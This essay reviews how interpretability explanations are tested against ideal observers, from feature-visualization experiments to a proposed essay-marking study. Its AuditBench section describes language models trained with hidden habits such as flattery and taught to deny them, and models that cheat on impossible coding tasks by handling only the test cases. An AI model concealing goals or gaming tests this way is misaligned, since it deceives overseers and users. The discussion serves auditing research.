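Like other explanations, explanations of a model's internal workings can fail because they lack information or because people don't extract it. To distinguish these failures, a study must give people and an observer the same task and information, and the observer must be able to outperform people. Studies of internal workings rarely meet both conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy at predicting the model with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. This is the behavioural value again, and either failure could make it low.

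### Which picture activates the unit?

The most careful experiments with people borrow their design from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested feature visualizations, a popular way of explaining units in image classifiers. A program makes these synthetic pictures by adjusting an image until the chosen unit responds very strongly.

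On each trial, participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They had to choose which of two new photographs also activated the unit strongly, and then learned whether they were right. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference pictures and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

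Without any reference pictures, people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. This control shows that they could not find the answer from the two new photographs alone, for instance by choosing the one with the more striking subject. In a second experiment with 23 people, reference photographs again led to higher scores, at 91% against 72%. Experts on such networks did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret gave only slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones.

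Photographs clearly worked better than synthetic pictures, but the experiment doesn't show why. The first experiment's scores correspond to a d′ of 1.3 with synthetic pictures and 2.0 with photographs, and the square of their ratio is about 42%. That figure depends both on how much information the synthetic pictures contain compared with the photographs and on how efficiently people use each. Separating the two requires an ideal observer that does the same task, and Borowski and colleagues tested only people.

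An ideal observer would be more useful if it knew only what people know, such as what objects and textures look like and that the unit responds to something the reference pictures share. An observer that had the network itself would not help, because it would almost never be wrong with either kind of reference.

Borowski and colleagues also made the task as easy as they could by taking the new photographs from the extremes of each unit's responses. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, examined how people perform when the task is harder. They recruited more than 1,900 people online and tested 767 units from nine image models. Participants practised first, and easy "catch" trials identified those who were not paying attention. About 76,000 of the 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

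In the easy version, people scored about 80% with photographs as references, and larger or newer models were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier. The researchers then tested two models using slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply, and it dropped almost to chance with synthetic references.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people understand little of a unit's overall behaviour. This fairly describes what people could do, but it does not explain why they did poorly. The reference pictures still came from the extremes of the unit's responses, so they may have contained too little information about milder responses for anyone to do well.

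### Replacing the human judges

Testing every unit of one small network in this way would cost about $25,000, so researchers have tried to automate the judging. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) repeated the forced-choice task with programs that measure how similar two pictures are. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this idea into a machine judge and compared its judgments closely with people's.

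The judge uses DreamSim, a similarity measure whose developers had trained it to match human judgments. For each new photograph, it calculates

Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating references

It then estimates the probability of choosing the right photograph as

p = σ(α × (Δ of the right photograph − Δ of the wrong one))

where σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α sets how confident the judge is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

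Across 14 sets of human results, the judge's average scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. For individual units the correlation was 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82, because each unit's human score is based on about 30 answers and so varies randomly.

The researchers also tested the judge's predictions on new people. In each of two networks, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99, and the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in one network and 0.59 in the other. As predicted, the 236 people they recruited found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder.

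In this study, people and a model observer did the same kind of task with the same kind of pictures, but the observer imitates people. The researchers used 5% of the units that people had judged to set α so that the observer's scores would cover about the same range as human scores. This adjustment removes the difference between the two sets of scores, which an efficiency calculation needs. If the observer and people both score 60% on a unit, the pictures may lack information, or both may miss the same clue. Medical researchers use human-like observers of this kind to predict how radiologists will perform, but the observer's agreement with people does not show how well either uses the pictures.

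The results may still help explain why people did worse on the harder trials. The 14 sets of results come from only nine models, because people had judged two of the models in several settings, apparently at different levels of difficulty. If so, the judge must have done worse on the harder trials too. Some of the fall in human accuracy would then reflect weaker evidence on the screen, at least for an observer that relies on overall similarity, though a better observer might have lost less accuracy.

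Zimmermann and colleagues used an automated judge to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that using human judges would have cost over a billion dollars. Models that classified pictures more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. In a first exploratory test on a vision model, features from sparse autoencoders scored no better overall than the original units. The researchers had checked the automated judge against people only on ordinary units, so the sparse autoencoder result needs a human test before we rely on it.

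A machine that receives the same pictures as people may disagree with them. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared people with an emotion-recognition network on pictures with some pixels masked, using three explanation methods. People's accuracy differed clearly between the methods, but the network's accuracy gave no clear ranking. This was also a real comparison between people and an observer, but it tested explanations of decisions, not of units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead computes properties such as "clarity", meaning how easily someone can see the common theme in a feature's examples. Its user studies check whether these measures match human perception, not how much information people fail to extract.

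### Scoring a description of a neuron

For language models, explanations of neurons and features are usually short descriptions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential way to score them. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* outlines its three steps. First, the researchers give GPT-4 pieces of text with a neuron's activations, and it writes a description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator, using the description to predict how the neuron will respond to text. Finally, the researchers score the description by how closely the predicted activations match the real ones.

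The researchers applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older language model. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly.

The simulator is a model observer, so a poor score may mean that either the simulator or the description needs improving. Suppose a neuron responds only to the names of months, and the description is "month names". A weak simulator might predict a response to the "may" in "you may go", which would lower the score even though the description is perfect. If the description is instead "words about time", even a perfect simulator would predict responses to "Tuesday" and "clock", and the score would be low because the description is too broad.

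Some neurons, such as one that responds to months, cheeses and the ends of quotations, also can't be fully described in a short phrase, however well GPT-4 writes. OpenAI lists this among the method's limitations.

Changing one step while keeping the other fixed can separate the causes, as when Suchow and Pelli replaced either detecting or combining with a program. If a larger simulator gets a higher score from the same description, the smaller one missed something in it. If a new description gets a higher score from the same simulator, the old description caused the lower score, at least for that simulator. Bills and colleagues varied both the describer and the simulator. OpenAI reports that more capable models wrote higher-scoring descriptions, but that GPT-4's were still worse than those written by people. The descriptions therefore account for at least some of the poor scores.

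*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) takes each description literally instead of using predicted activations. If the description is "month names", the neuron should respond to all texts that mention a month and to no others. The researchers tested the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained. Even these neurons responded in only 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would.

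The test did not use a simulator, so a weak simulator cannot explain the poor results. The descriptions themselves were wrong or too broad, and Bills and colleagues had also noticed that descriptions tended to be too broad. However, reading the descriptions literally is a strict standard. A reader who took "month names" as a tendency rather than a rule could still make useful predictions from it.

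The same researchers also tested whether each neuron affects how the model handles the concepts in its description, and found little to no causal effect, even for the highest-scoring descriptions. A description can therefore help a reader predict when a neuron will be active without helping them predict what the model will do. More recent work offers other ways to score descriptions, including five in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. But when a model reads the descriptions to score them, the score depends on how well that model reads.

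People wrote and evaluated descriptions in the original project, but the simulator's score by itself measures only how much one machine can get from another's description. The score involves neither people nor an ideal observer, although it resembles a comparison between them.

### Which model learned from toxic comments?

Guo and colleagues estimated an ideal reader's score in their audit of two small language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. The reader had to decide which model had responded to a comment. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features and showed the descriptions of the one to five most important features.

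The ideal reader's score rose until it had three features and then levelled off. With three features, the descriptions alone contained about 96% of the information available for the task. But the actual reader's accuracy barely improved, gaining 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the reader failed to extract much of the available information, and they suggest training as a remedy.

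However, the "human" decisions all came from Qwen3-14B, a language model that the researchers prompted to play the reader. The same model had written the feature descriptions. The result shows that one language model made poor use of these descriptions on one task, and people might have done better or worse.

Even for Qwen3-14B, the gap may overstate how poorly it used the descriptions. The ideal reader knew how often each group of descriptions occurred with each model. Suppose a feature for sports scores was active more often in the model trained on non-toxic comments. The ideal reader would use this clue, but nobody could guess the connection without examples, and Qwen3-14B received none. The prompt also asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is a slightly different question. A model trained on toxic comments can produce a harmless reply, and a reader who judged mainly by the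 reply would answer "no". Practice with feedback, or a prompt that described the two models, would make the comparison fairer.

The small gains are also uncertain because the two prompts differed in more than the features. The prompt with features began by telling Qwen3-14B that it was a model security analyst, and the prompt without features did not. With differences as small as 0.02 to 0.04, this change in wording could account for part of the effect or could have hidden a larger one.

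Increasing the number of features from three to five hardly changed the ideal reader's score but doubled Qwen3-14B's gain, which is consistent with failed extraction. The extra features probably repeated information that an ideal reader already had, and a weaker reader may benefit from seeing it again in a different form.

### Trained readers and investigating agents

Researchers have also begun to train language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. As with the networks that medical researchers train on a scanner's raw data, an oracle's failure does not show that the information was missing from the activations. The oracle's answers are themselves an explanation, and whoever reads them may also fail to use them.

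In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this second step by measuring how much various tools help an automated investigator. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI, and taught each version not to admit its habit. The investigator, an agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each version and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden habit. It succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers ran it 16 times for each pairing of version and tool.

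| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the habit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote as if it were the user, in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| The model's answers after a program had supplied their first words, for many varied questions | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
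| Answers from the model after a change to its activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. Sparse autoencoder features made little difference on average. Activation oracles were among the best of the tools that use internal activity. They beat ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 habits on the easiest models to audit. But on the models with the strongest training against admitting their habits, tools of this kind lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

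We can diagnose part of this without calculating an ideal score. An extra tool cannot make an ideal investigator do worse, since the investigator can ignore it. When a tool lowers the success rate, the agent must be misreading the tool's output or using the tool at the expense of something better. The success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% with the honesty tool, so the problem was how the agent used it. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent also had a limit on how much it could write, so using a poor tool left less room for chatting.

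When a tool brings no improvement, it may have provided nothing useful, or the agent may have failed to use what it provided. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore also tested the tools' outputs without an investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses, which the researchers graded the same way as the agent's. In the other, a stronger model was told the hidden habit and judged whether each output provided strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call a "tool-to-agent gap".

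The first test is the better benchmark because the same model reads the evidence both with and without having to run an investigation. The second makes the evidence look more useful than it is, because a clue is much easier to recognise when you already know the answer. Neither test used exactly the evidence the agent saw. For the sparse autoencoder, the tests used the examined model's response to a single question about its goals, while the agent received features from 50 prompts. The gap between the test results and the agent's results is therefore not a precise measure of how much information the agent failed to use.

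The records of the investigations give more direct evidence. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which hint at this cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue a text, the agent never did so. When a program did this for the agent with many different texts, the success rate rose to 58.0%.

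Features can also help the agent decide what to ask. With one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent discovered this opposition in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using autoencoder features, which drew its attention to regulation. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14 runs. But supplying the first words of the model's answers to many varied questions led to success in 15 runs, without any access to the model's internal activity.

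As in the toxic-comment audit, no people took part in these tests, which compare two ways of using a language model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the agent's procedure as modelled on that of a thoughtful human investigator, but this is not evidence that people would make the same mistakes. Human teams have played a similar game, and three out of four found a model's hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues used agents partly because people cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer. They found that the help an agent got in using a tool mattered as much as the tool itself, and they say this may change as agents become more capable, so the results with Claude Haiku 4.5 may not hold for stronger investigators.

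## Which parts of the vision method carry over, and how should a study use them?

Vision scientists can use an ideal observer because they control almost everything in their experiments. They write the program that makes the pictures, choose the question, add noise until even a perfect observer makes mistakes, and test people with a lot of practice. Studies of AI explanations meet these conditions only when researchers arrange them, and some conditions are harder to arrange than others.

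### The conditions vision scientists rely on

An ideal observer needs to know how often each display occurs with each answer. Yuille and Kersten point out that vision scientists usually get these probabilities by using simple artificial images. The same approach works for explanations. Baer and colleagues invented both the curves and the AI, so they knew exactly where each heatmap belonged. They could not have been sure of this with a trained network, which can classify the curves correctly while relying on something other than the peaks and valleys they added. For real models, researchers have to train an observer on examples, and its score is only a lower limit on the ideal observer's score.

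Agreeing on the task is harder, because people use the same explanation for different purposes. The reader who learns the most from an explanation may not do best at a given task. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2018), in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*, simulated a creature looking for a moving source of food. The search strategy that minimized uncertainty about the source always produced the best-informed creature, but other strategies found more food unless the source moved very unpredictably. Researchers therefore have to fix the task and its scoring before they can say which reader, or which explanation, is best.

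The ideal observer also has to make some mistakes. Researchers can usually arrange this by showing fewer cases or adding errors to the explanation. Unlike visual noise, though, an error that people notice may lead them to distrust the explanation and stop using it.

Practice is harder to carry over, because vision experiments often test a few people for thousands of trials, while studies of explanations test many novices on perhaps 20 questions each. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) describes how inexperience can distort results. People combined sight and touch poorly when they had to judge a surface's slant by feeling it with one finger, possibly because they would normally use several. Long training could reduce this distortion, but many people who use explanations at work are novices too, so it could also remove the difficulty that the researcher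 wants to study. It is better to give the model observer the same practice cases as the people.

Visual noise also doesn't favour any particular wrong answer, but an explanation can be wrong in a consistent and plausible way, and its readers usually can't check it. This condition fails most often outside the laboratory, and its failure leads to one of the three cases below in which a simple comparison with the ideal goes wrong.

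### An explanation in a code nobody can read

Suppose an explanation consists of eight lights, each on or off at random. The model answers "yes" when an odd number of certain lights are on, but nobody tells the reader which lights count. Guo and colleagues' ideal reader already knows how signals relate to the truth, so it would always be right. People would probably score about 50%. The comparison would correctly show that the information was there, but by this standard, translating an explanation into a secret code would not make it any worse.

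The comparison is more useful with a graded series of observers, each performing as well as possible within certain human limits. In this example, any combination of the eight lights might count, which gives 256 equally likely rules.

| Observer | Correct answers on new cases |
|---|---|
| Knows which lights count | 100% |
| Works out the rule from 20 practice cases, with perfect memory and unlimited time | Almost 100% |
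| Does the same but remembers only eight practice cases | 81% |
| Remembers only five practice cases | 56% |
| Considers only rules about a single light, when the true rule uses several | 50% |

Five practice cases usually narrow the 256 rules to eight, and for most new cases four of these give "yes" and four give "no". If people also score about 56%, limited memory could explain the result, and keeping the practice cases on the screen might help. A researcher could represent limited time similarly, by restricting how many rules the observer can check before it answers. In practice, the best remedy here would be to tell people the rule.

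The choice of limits is partly arbitrary. Changing the memory limit from eight cases to five lowers the benchmark from 81% to 56%, and nobody knows how many such cases a person can hold in mind. The effect of each limit also depends on the order in which the limits are added, so the ladder can't attribute a fixed share of the lost accuracy to each one. Limiting the memory of an observer with unlimited reasoning lowers its score by up to 44 percentage points, but an observer that considers only single lights already scores 50%, so limiting its memory doesn't lower its score.

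Researchers can at least choose the limits before they see the results. They could measure people's memory and reading speed on a separate task, put those values into the observer, and predict how well people will do with the explanation. They can also test limits in combination, as *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* does with a family of observers that may have noisy senses, a poor estimate of the base rates, or occasional lapses of attention. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* explains that studies that don't compare such combinations can't distinguish people who use the wrong strategy from people who use the right one imprecisely.

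Leaving out a real limit is also a mistake. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for* shows that if people add random error when they enter their answers, nobody could match an ideal observer without that error. Limits may also differ between tasks. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) found that when people choose among several options, they lose most of the information from their senses before they decide. An observer whose limits match people's on yes-or-no questions may therefore extract more information than people can when there are six possible answers.

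### A false explanation that people believe

Suppose 70% of a hiring model's rejections are because of the applicant's postcode and 30% are because of lack of experience. The written explanation always gives lack of experience as the reason. The reader has to name the real reason for each rejection.

The ideal reader knows that the explanation is always the same, so it ignores the text, answers "postcode" every time, and is right 70% of the time. People who believe the explanation are right 30% of the time. Without the explanation or the base rates, they would have guessed and been right 50% of the time.

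The ideal reader scores 70% with or without the explanation, so the text contained no information about the reason. People understood the text perfectly, but scored only 30% because they trusted it. If we compared only the two scores with the explanation, we would mistake this for failed extraction and conclude that people needed training.

An observer that takes every explanation at face value would help confirm this. It would score 30%, like the people who believed the text. Equal scores could be a coincidence, so the researcher should also check whether people and this observer give the same answers to the same cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) offers a measure for this, error consistency, which tests whether two decision-makers agree more often than they would by chance.

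A high ideal score doesn't show that an explanation is honest. If the text always gave the wrong reason, the ideal reader would reverse it and never make a mistake. The vision method therefore treats a consistently false explanation as just as informative as a true one, even though it would badly mislead most people.

Experiments confirm that people can do worse with a bad explanation than with none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people studied a classifier's decisions with explanations and then predicted new decisions. Uninformative explanations made their predictions less accurate. Baer and colleagues describe three other experiments in which wrong explanations lowered performance. In one, people identified birds with an AI's help, and non-experts' performance dropped most. All three measured how well people did the task with the AI, so the wrong explanations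 may have changed how much people relied on it without changing how well they understood it.

### A reader who knows more than the ideal

Suppose the task is to predict which flights will be late, and an ideal reader with the recorded data and the explanation is right 75% of the time. A frequent flyer who knows that one airport often has morning fog is right 80% of the time. The usual formula gives this person an efficiency of 156%, from which the researcher can at least tell that the ideal reader lacks some relevant information.

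Outside knowledge is harder to notice when it only makes up for a failure to use the explanation. Another flyer might ignore the explanation, rely on the fog, and also score 75%. This person would appear 100% efficient despite extracting nothing from the explanation.

One solution is to also give the ideal reader people's unaided answers, as Guo and colleagues do. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, by Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, recommends this too.

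Researchers can also choose a task in which outside knowledge is useless or misleading. Baer and colleagues used random curves partly to make it useless. One experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* made it misleading by using a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased with their choice of husky and wolf pictures, so people who relied on what they knew about the animals predicted its answers poorly. These controls make the result easier to interpret, but they also make the task less like everyday use, where outside knowledge often makes an explanation helpful.

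### Should anyone measure people against an ideal?

Vision scientists disagree about how much the ideal observer should matter. Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight kinds of perceptual task and found that people fell short of the ideal in all of them. Averaging across people can hide these shortfalls. In one experiment, 17 people each completed four sessions of 480 trials, judging which way a pattern was tilted. People in such studies often look unbiased as a group, but in 57 of the 68 sessions the person significantly favoured one answer.

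Rahnev and Denison's deeper objection is that "optimal" has no fixed meaning. To calculate the best decision, a researcher has to specify how the display affects the senses, what the person expected beforehand, how bad each mistake is, and how the person chooses an answer. Adjusting some of these assumptions can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In their extreme example, someone who closes their eyes and guesses is optimal if we judge only how well they use the information that reaches them. The same could happen with the ladder of observers, since anyone becomes 100% efficient if we add enough limits to the observer they are compared with.

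Rahnev and Denison therefore want researchers to stop asking whether people are optimal and to build models that predict what people do, including their mistakes. In a commentary published with the article, Bradley Love agrees and suggests comparing many models without treating the optimal one as special. In another commentary, Romain Brette objects that ideal observers leave out the hardest part of perception, because the researcher tells them which things can vary, while people have to discover this for themselves. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* similarly compares the ideal observer to an all-knowing being.

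The defenders reply that an ideal helps to explain mistakes. Laura Geurts and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged tilted lines to be closer to vertical or horizontal than they were. This bias was a flaw in their judgments because all tilts were equally common in the experiment. The experimenters calculated which expectations would lead an ideal observer to make the same errors. Those expectations resembled the mix of orientations in the environment, where vertical and horizontal lines are especially common. People apparently made the errors because they applied expectations that suit their usual environment to an unusual task.

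Andrew Howes and Richard Lewis argue that assuming people use the best strategy available to them makes theories easier to test. In their example, people respond to a pattern with their hands and to a tone with their voice. If researchers may choose any strategy for the person, the results can fit both a theory in which the mind does one thing at a time and a theory in which it does both at once. Howes and colleagues instead set the limits from people's performance on the single tasks, then calculated the best strategy under each theory. With this method, the one-at-a-time theory predicted the results better.

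Claire Chambers and Konrad Kording doubt that the field is as preoccupied with optimality as Rahnev and Denison suggest. Of 185 articles they examined, 30% claimed people were optimal or nearly optimal, and 25% claimed they were not.

A study that tests an explanation doesn't have to settle whether human perception is optimal, because the ideal score is used only to show what the information allowed. Rahnev and Denison accept this use and call comparisons with the optimum "immensely helpful" when they are part of a specific model. Their warning still applies when the study tries to explain why people fall short of the ideal, because the gap alone doesn't show the cause. Brette's objection is more serious for explanations. Someone facing an unfamiliar AI model has to work out what kinds of rule it might follow, and an ideal reader that starts with a short list of possible rules skips much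 of that work.

### What to tell participants

Hullman, Kale and Hartline defend the ideal reader on different grounds. They argue that a researcher who calls a decision bad must have a standard for a good one, and that participants must have enough information to meet it. They don't assume that people reason perfectly.

A review checked whether 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Seven of the studies asked about matters with no correct answer, such as taste in music. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying on the AI too much. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in only some. Four more described their methods too vaguely to tell. Only seven of the 39 used the same scoring rule to reward participants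 and to judge their answers.

To illustrate the problem, Hullman, Kale and Hartline imagine an experiment on election forecasts. Participants see a forecast, decide whether to vote, and win money if their candidate wins. The experimenters decide that the best chart is the one that makes participants' voting depend most on how close the race is. But voting costs nothing, and the simulated election ignores the participant's vote. No decision is better than any other, so the experiment can't show that one chart leads to better decisions.

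Before the test begins, participants need to know:

- what the possible truths are and which answers they can give;
- how many points or how much money each answer earns in each situation;
- how common each possible truth is, unless the display already gives them the probability they need;
- how the explanation relates to the truth, either in words or through enough practice cases with correct answers.

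The information given to participants also has to match the cases they are tested on. Hullman, Kale and Hartline found studies that told participants a model's overall accuracy and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

Once participants have this information, there are four places where they can lose points. The table adds a likely remedy for each.

| Loss | What goes wrong | Likely remedy |
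|---|---|---|
| Prior loss | The person has the wrong idea of how common each possibility is | State the base rates more clearly |
| Receiver loss | The person does not get the information out of the display | Improve the display or provide practice |
| Updating loss | The person gets the information but gives it too much or too little weight | Show the resulting probability |
| Optimization loss | The person reaches a sound belief but chooses a poor action | Explain the scoring or recommend an action |

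Misunderstood instructions can cause any of these losses, so researchers should also check that participants understood the task. A study that leaves something out can still compare treatments. If one randomly assigned group does better than another, the difference in treatment probably caused it, but the researchers can't conclude that either group used the information poorly.

### A study design, with invented numbers

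Suppose a school is considering AI models to mark essays and wants to know whether each one rewards or penalizes length. To help teachers find out, a researcher designs an explanation in the form of a chart with nine bars. Each bar shows how much a model's mark for one essay changed when the researcher made the essay longer without making it better. The numbers in this example are invented.

First, the researcher defines the target and the scoring. Teachers say whether length raises or lowers a model's marks on average, and they earn one point for each correct answer. Length raises marks by an average of one in half the models and lowers them by the same amount in the other half. The bars for each model follow a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 3 marks. Every question is about a different model, so teachers can't memorize the answers. The researcher tells them all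 of this before they start.

Next, the researcher runs observers with and without the explanation. Without the chart, the screen shows only the essays, and a trained observer scores 50%. A higher score would have meant that something else on the screen revealed the answer. With the chart, the ideal observer averages the nine bars. This average has a standard deviation of 3 ÷ √9, or 1 mark. The two kinds of model are 2 marks apart, so d′ is 2 and the observer is right 84% of the time. For real marking models, the researcher would need to train several kinds of observer and use the best score.

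The third step is to make sure that the observer stays below a perfect score, and 84% leaves enough room.

The researcher then tests teachers under the same conditions. One group of 100 teachers sees the chart and another group of 100 does not, and each teacher answers 40 questions. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error for each group's average is about 2 points. Teachers average 50% ± 2 without the chart and 63% ± 2 with it. The chart helps, but their efficiency with it is only 11% (range 8% to 15%).

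An average of 63% could also arise if 38% of the teachers read the chart perfectly and the rest guessed, in which case no teacher would have an efficiency of 11%. But individual scores would then have a standard deviation of about 18 points, well above the 10 in this example.

We would expect an efficiency of 11% from teachers who look at only one of the nine bars, but also from teachers who look at all nine and estimate the average imprecisely. The researcher repeats some charts to distinguish these possibilities. Teachers who make a new random error each time should give the same answer both times on only 57% of the repeated charts. The actual figure is 90% ± 2, which suggests that they always use the same bar. The researcher then checks which bar best predicts the answers and finds that it is the left one.

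People may remember a chart they have already seen, which is less of a risk with a patch of visual static. The researcher therefore waits a day before repeating the chart and changes the essay titles, but keeps the bars in the same order, because rearranging them would change the answers of anyone who reads only the left bar.

In the sixth step, the researcher makes the explanation worse by a known amount, doubling the scatter of the bars and then doubling it again. New groups of 100 teachers see these charts.

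| Standard deviation of the bars | Ideal observer | Reader who uses one bar | Reader who averages all nine imprecisely | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marks | 84% | 63% | 63% | 63% ± 2 |
| 6 marks | 69% | 57% | 61% | 57% ± 2 |
| 12 marks | 60% | 53% | 58% | 54% ± 2 |

The teachers' scores match those of the reader who uses one bar, and they fall too quickly for the imprecise reader.

Finally, the researcher has a computer do one step of the reading, averaging the nine bars, and shows another 100 teachers the result as a single bar. They score 82% ± 2, an efficiency of about 84% (range 71% to 99%). Teachers can therefore read a bar and know what it means, but they don't combine the bars on their own. The remedy is to add the average to the chart and keep the nine bars for anyone who needs to judge how much the effect varies between essays.

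Other results would have suggested other remedies:

| Result | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Even the best observers score no higher with the explanation than without it | The explanation adds no information | Change the explanation |
| People do worse with the explanation and agree with the face-value observer | They trust a misleading explanation | Correct it, withdraw it or warn people |
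| Observers do well, but people often change their answers to repeated items | Random errors in reading | Make the display clearer, allow more time or combine several people's answers |
| People's answers repeat, and doing a step for them raises their score | They do that step badly | Let the computer do it, or teach it |
| People's answers repeat, but doing the step for them does not help | They may not know what the result means | Improve the instructions and practice |

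### What researchers have tried

Researchers have already done much of the first half of this design. Guo and colleagues specified targets and scores for explanation studies and estimated how well an ideal reader would do. In the furniture experiment by Chen and colleagues, trained observers and people did the same task with about the same amount of practice.

The experiment by Baer and colleagues is the best precedent for making an explanation worse in steps. Earlier studies had mostly compared different explanation methods, which also differ in appearance and complexity, so any of these differences could have affected people's scores. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the heatmap. But with about 50 people per group, they couldn't tell whether the smallest shift made a difference. A future study would need larger steps or more people.

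Their results also reveal a problem for the noise methods. As the heatmaps got worse, fewer people worked out how to predict the AI, but some still predicted it well. The calculation in the essay example assumes that everyone keeps the same strategy and only the evidence gets weaker. If some people give up or never discover the strategy, the average score may fall, and this could be mistaken for poor sampling or internal noise. Researchers would have to analyse each person's results separately, or first select people who can do the task with a perfect explanation.

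Nobody appears to have used double-pass testing or external-noise analysis on people who read AI explanations. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends methods from psychophysics, but for studying the networks themselves. The nearest precedent for repeated items comes from oil drilling. In *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (2020), people steered a simulated drill through rock, and two of the rounds were identical, which allowed a test of consistency. Few people drilled nearly the same path both times, and those who did got relatively low scores, so consistent answers can still be poor.

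Giving one reading step to a computer is also largely untried. In the house-price experiment, a program highlighted the features that people were most likely to overlook, so it did part of the reading for them. But unlike Suchow and Pelli's work with letters, the experiment did not measure how well people did each step.

The main practical obstacle is time. Neri collected at least 11,000 trials from each observer in a vision experiment. If each explanation took 30 seconds to read, that many trials would take more than 90 hours per person. Researchers will usually have to combine short sessions from many people, which can reveal a shared mistake but may average away mistakes that differ between readers.
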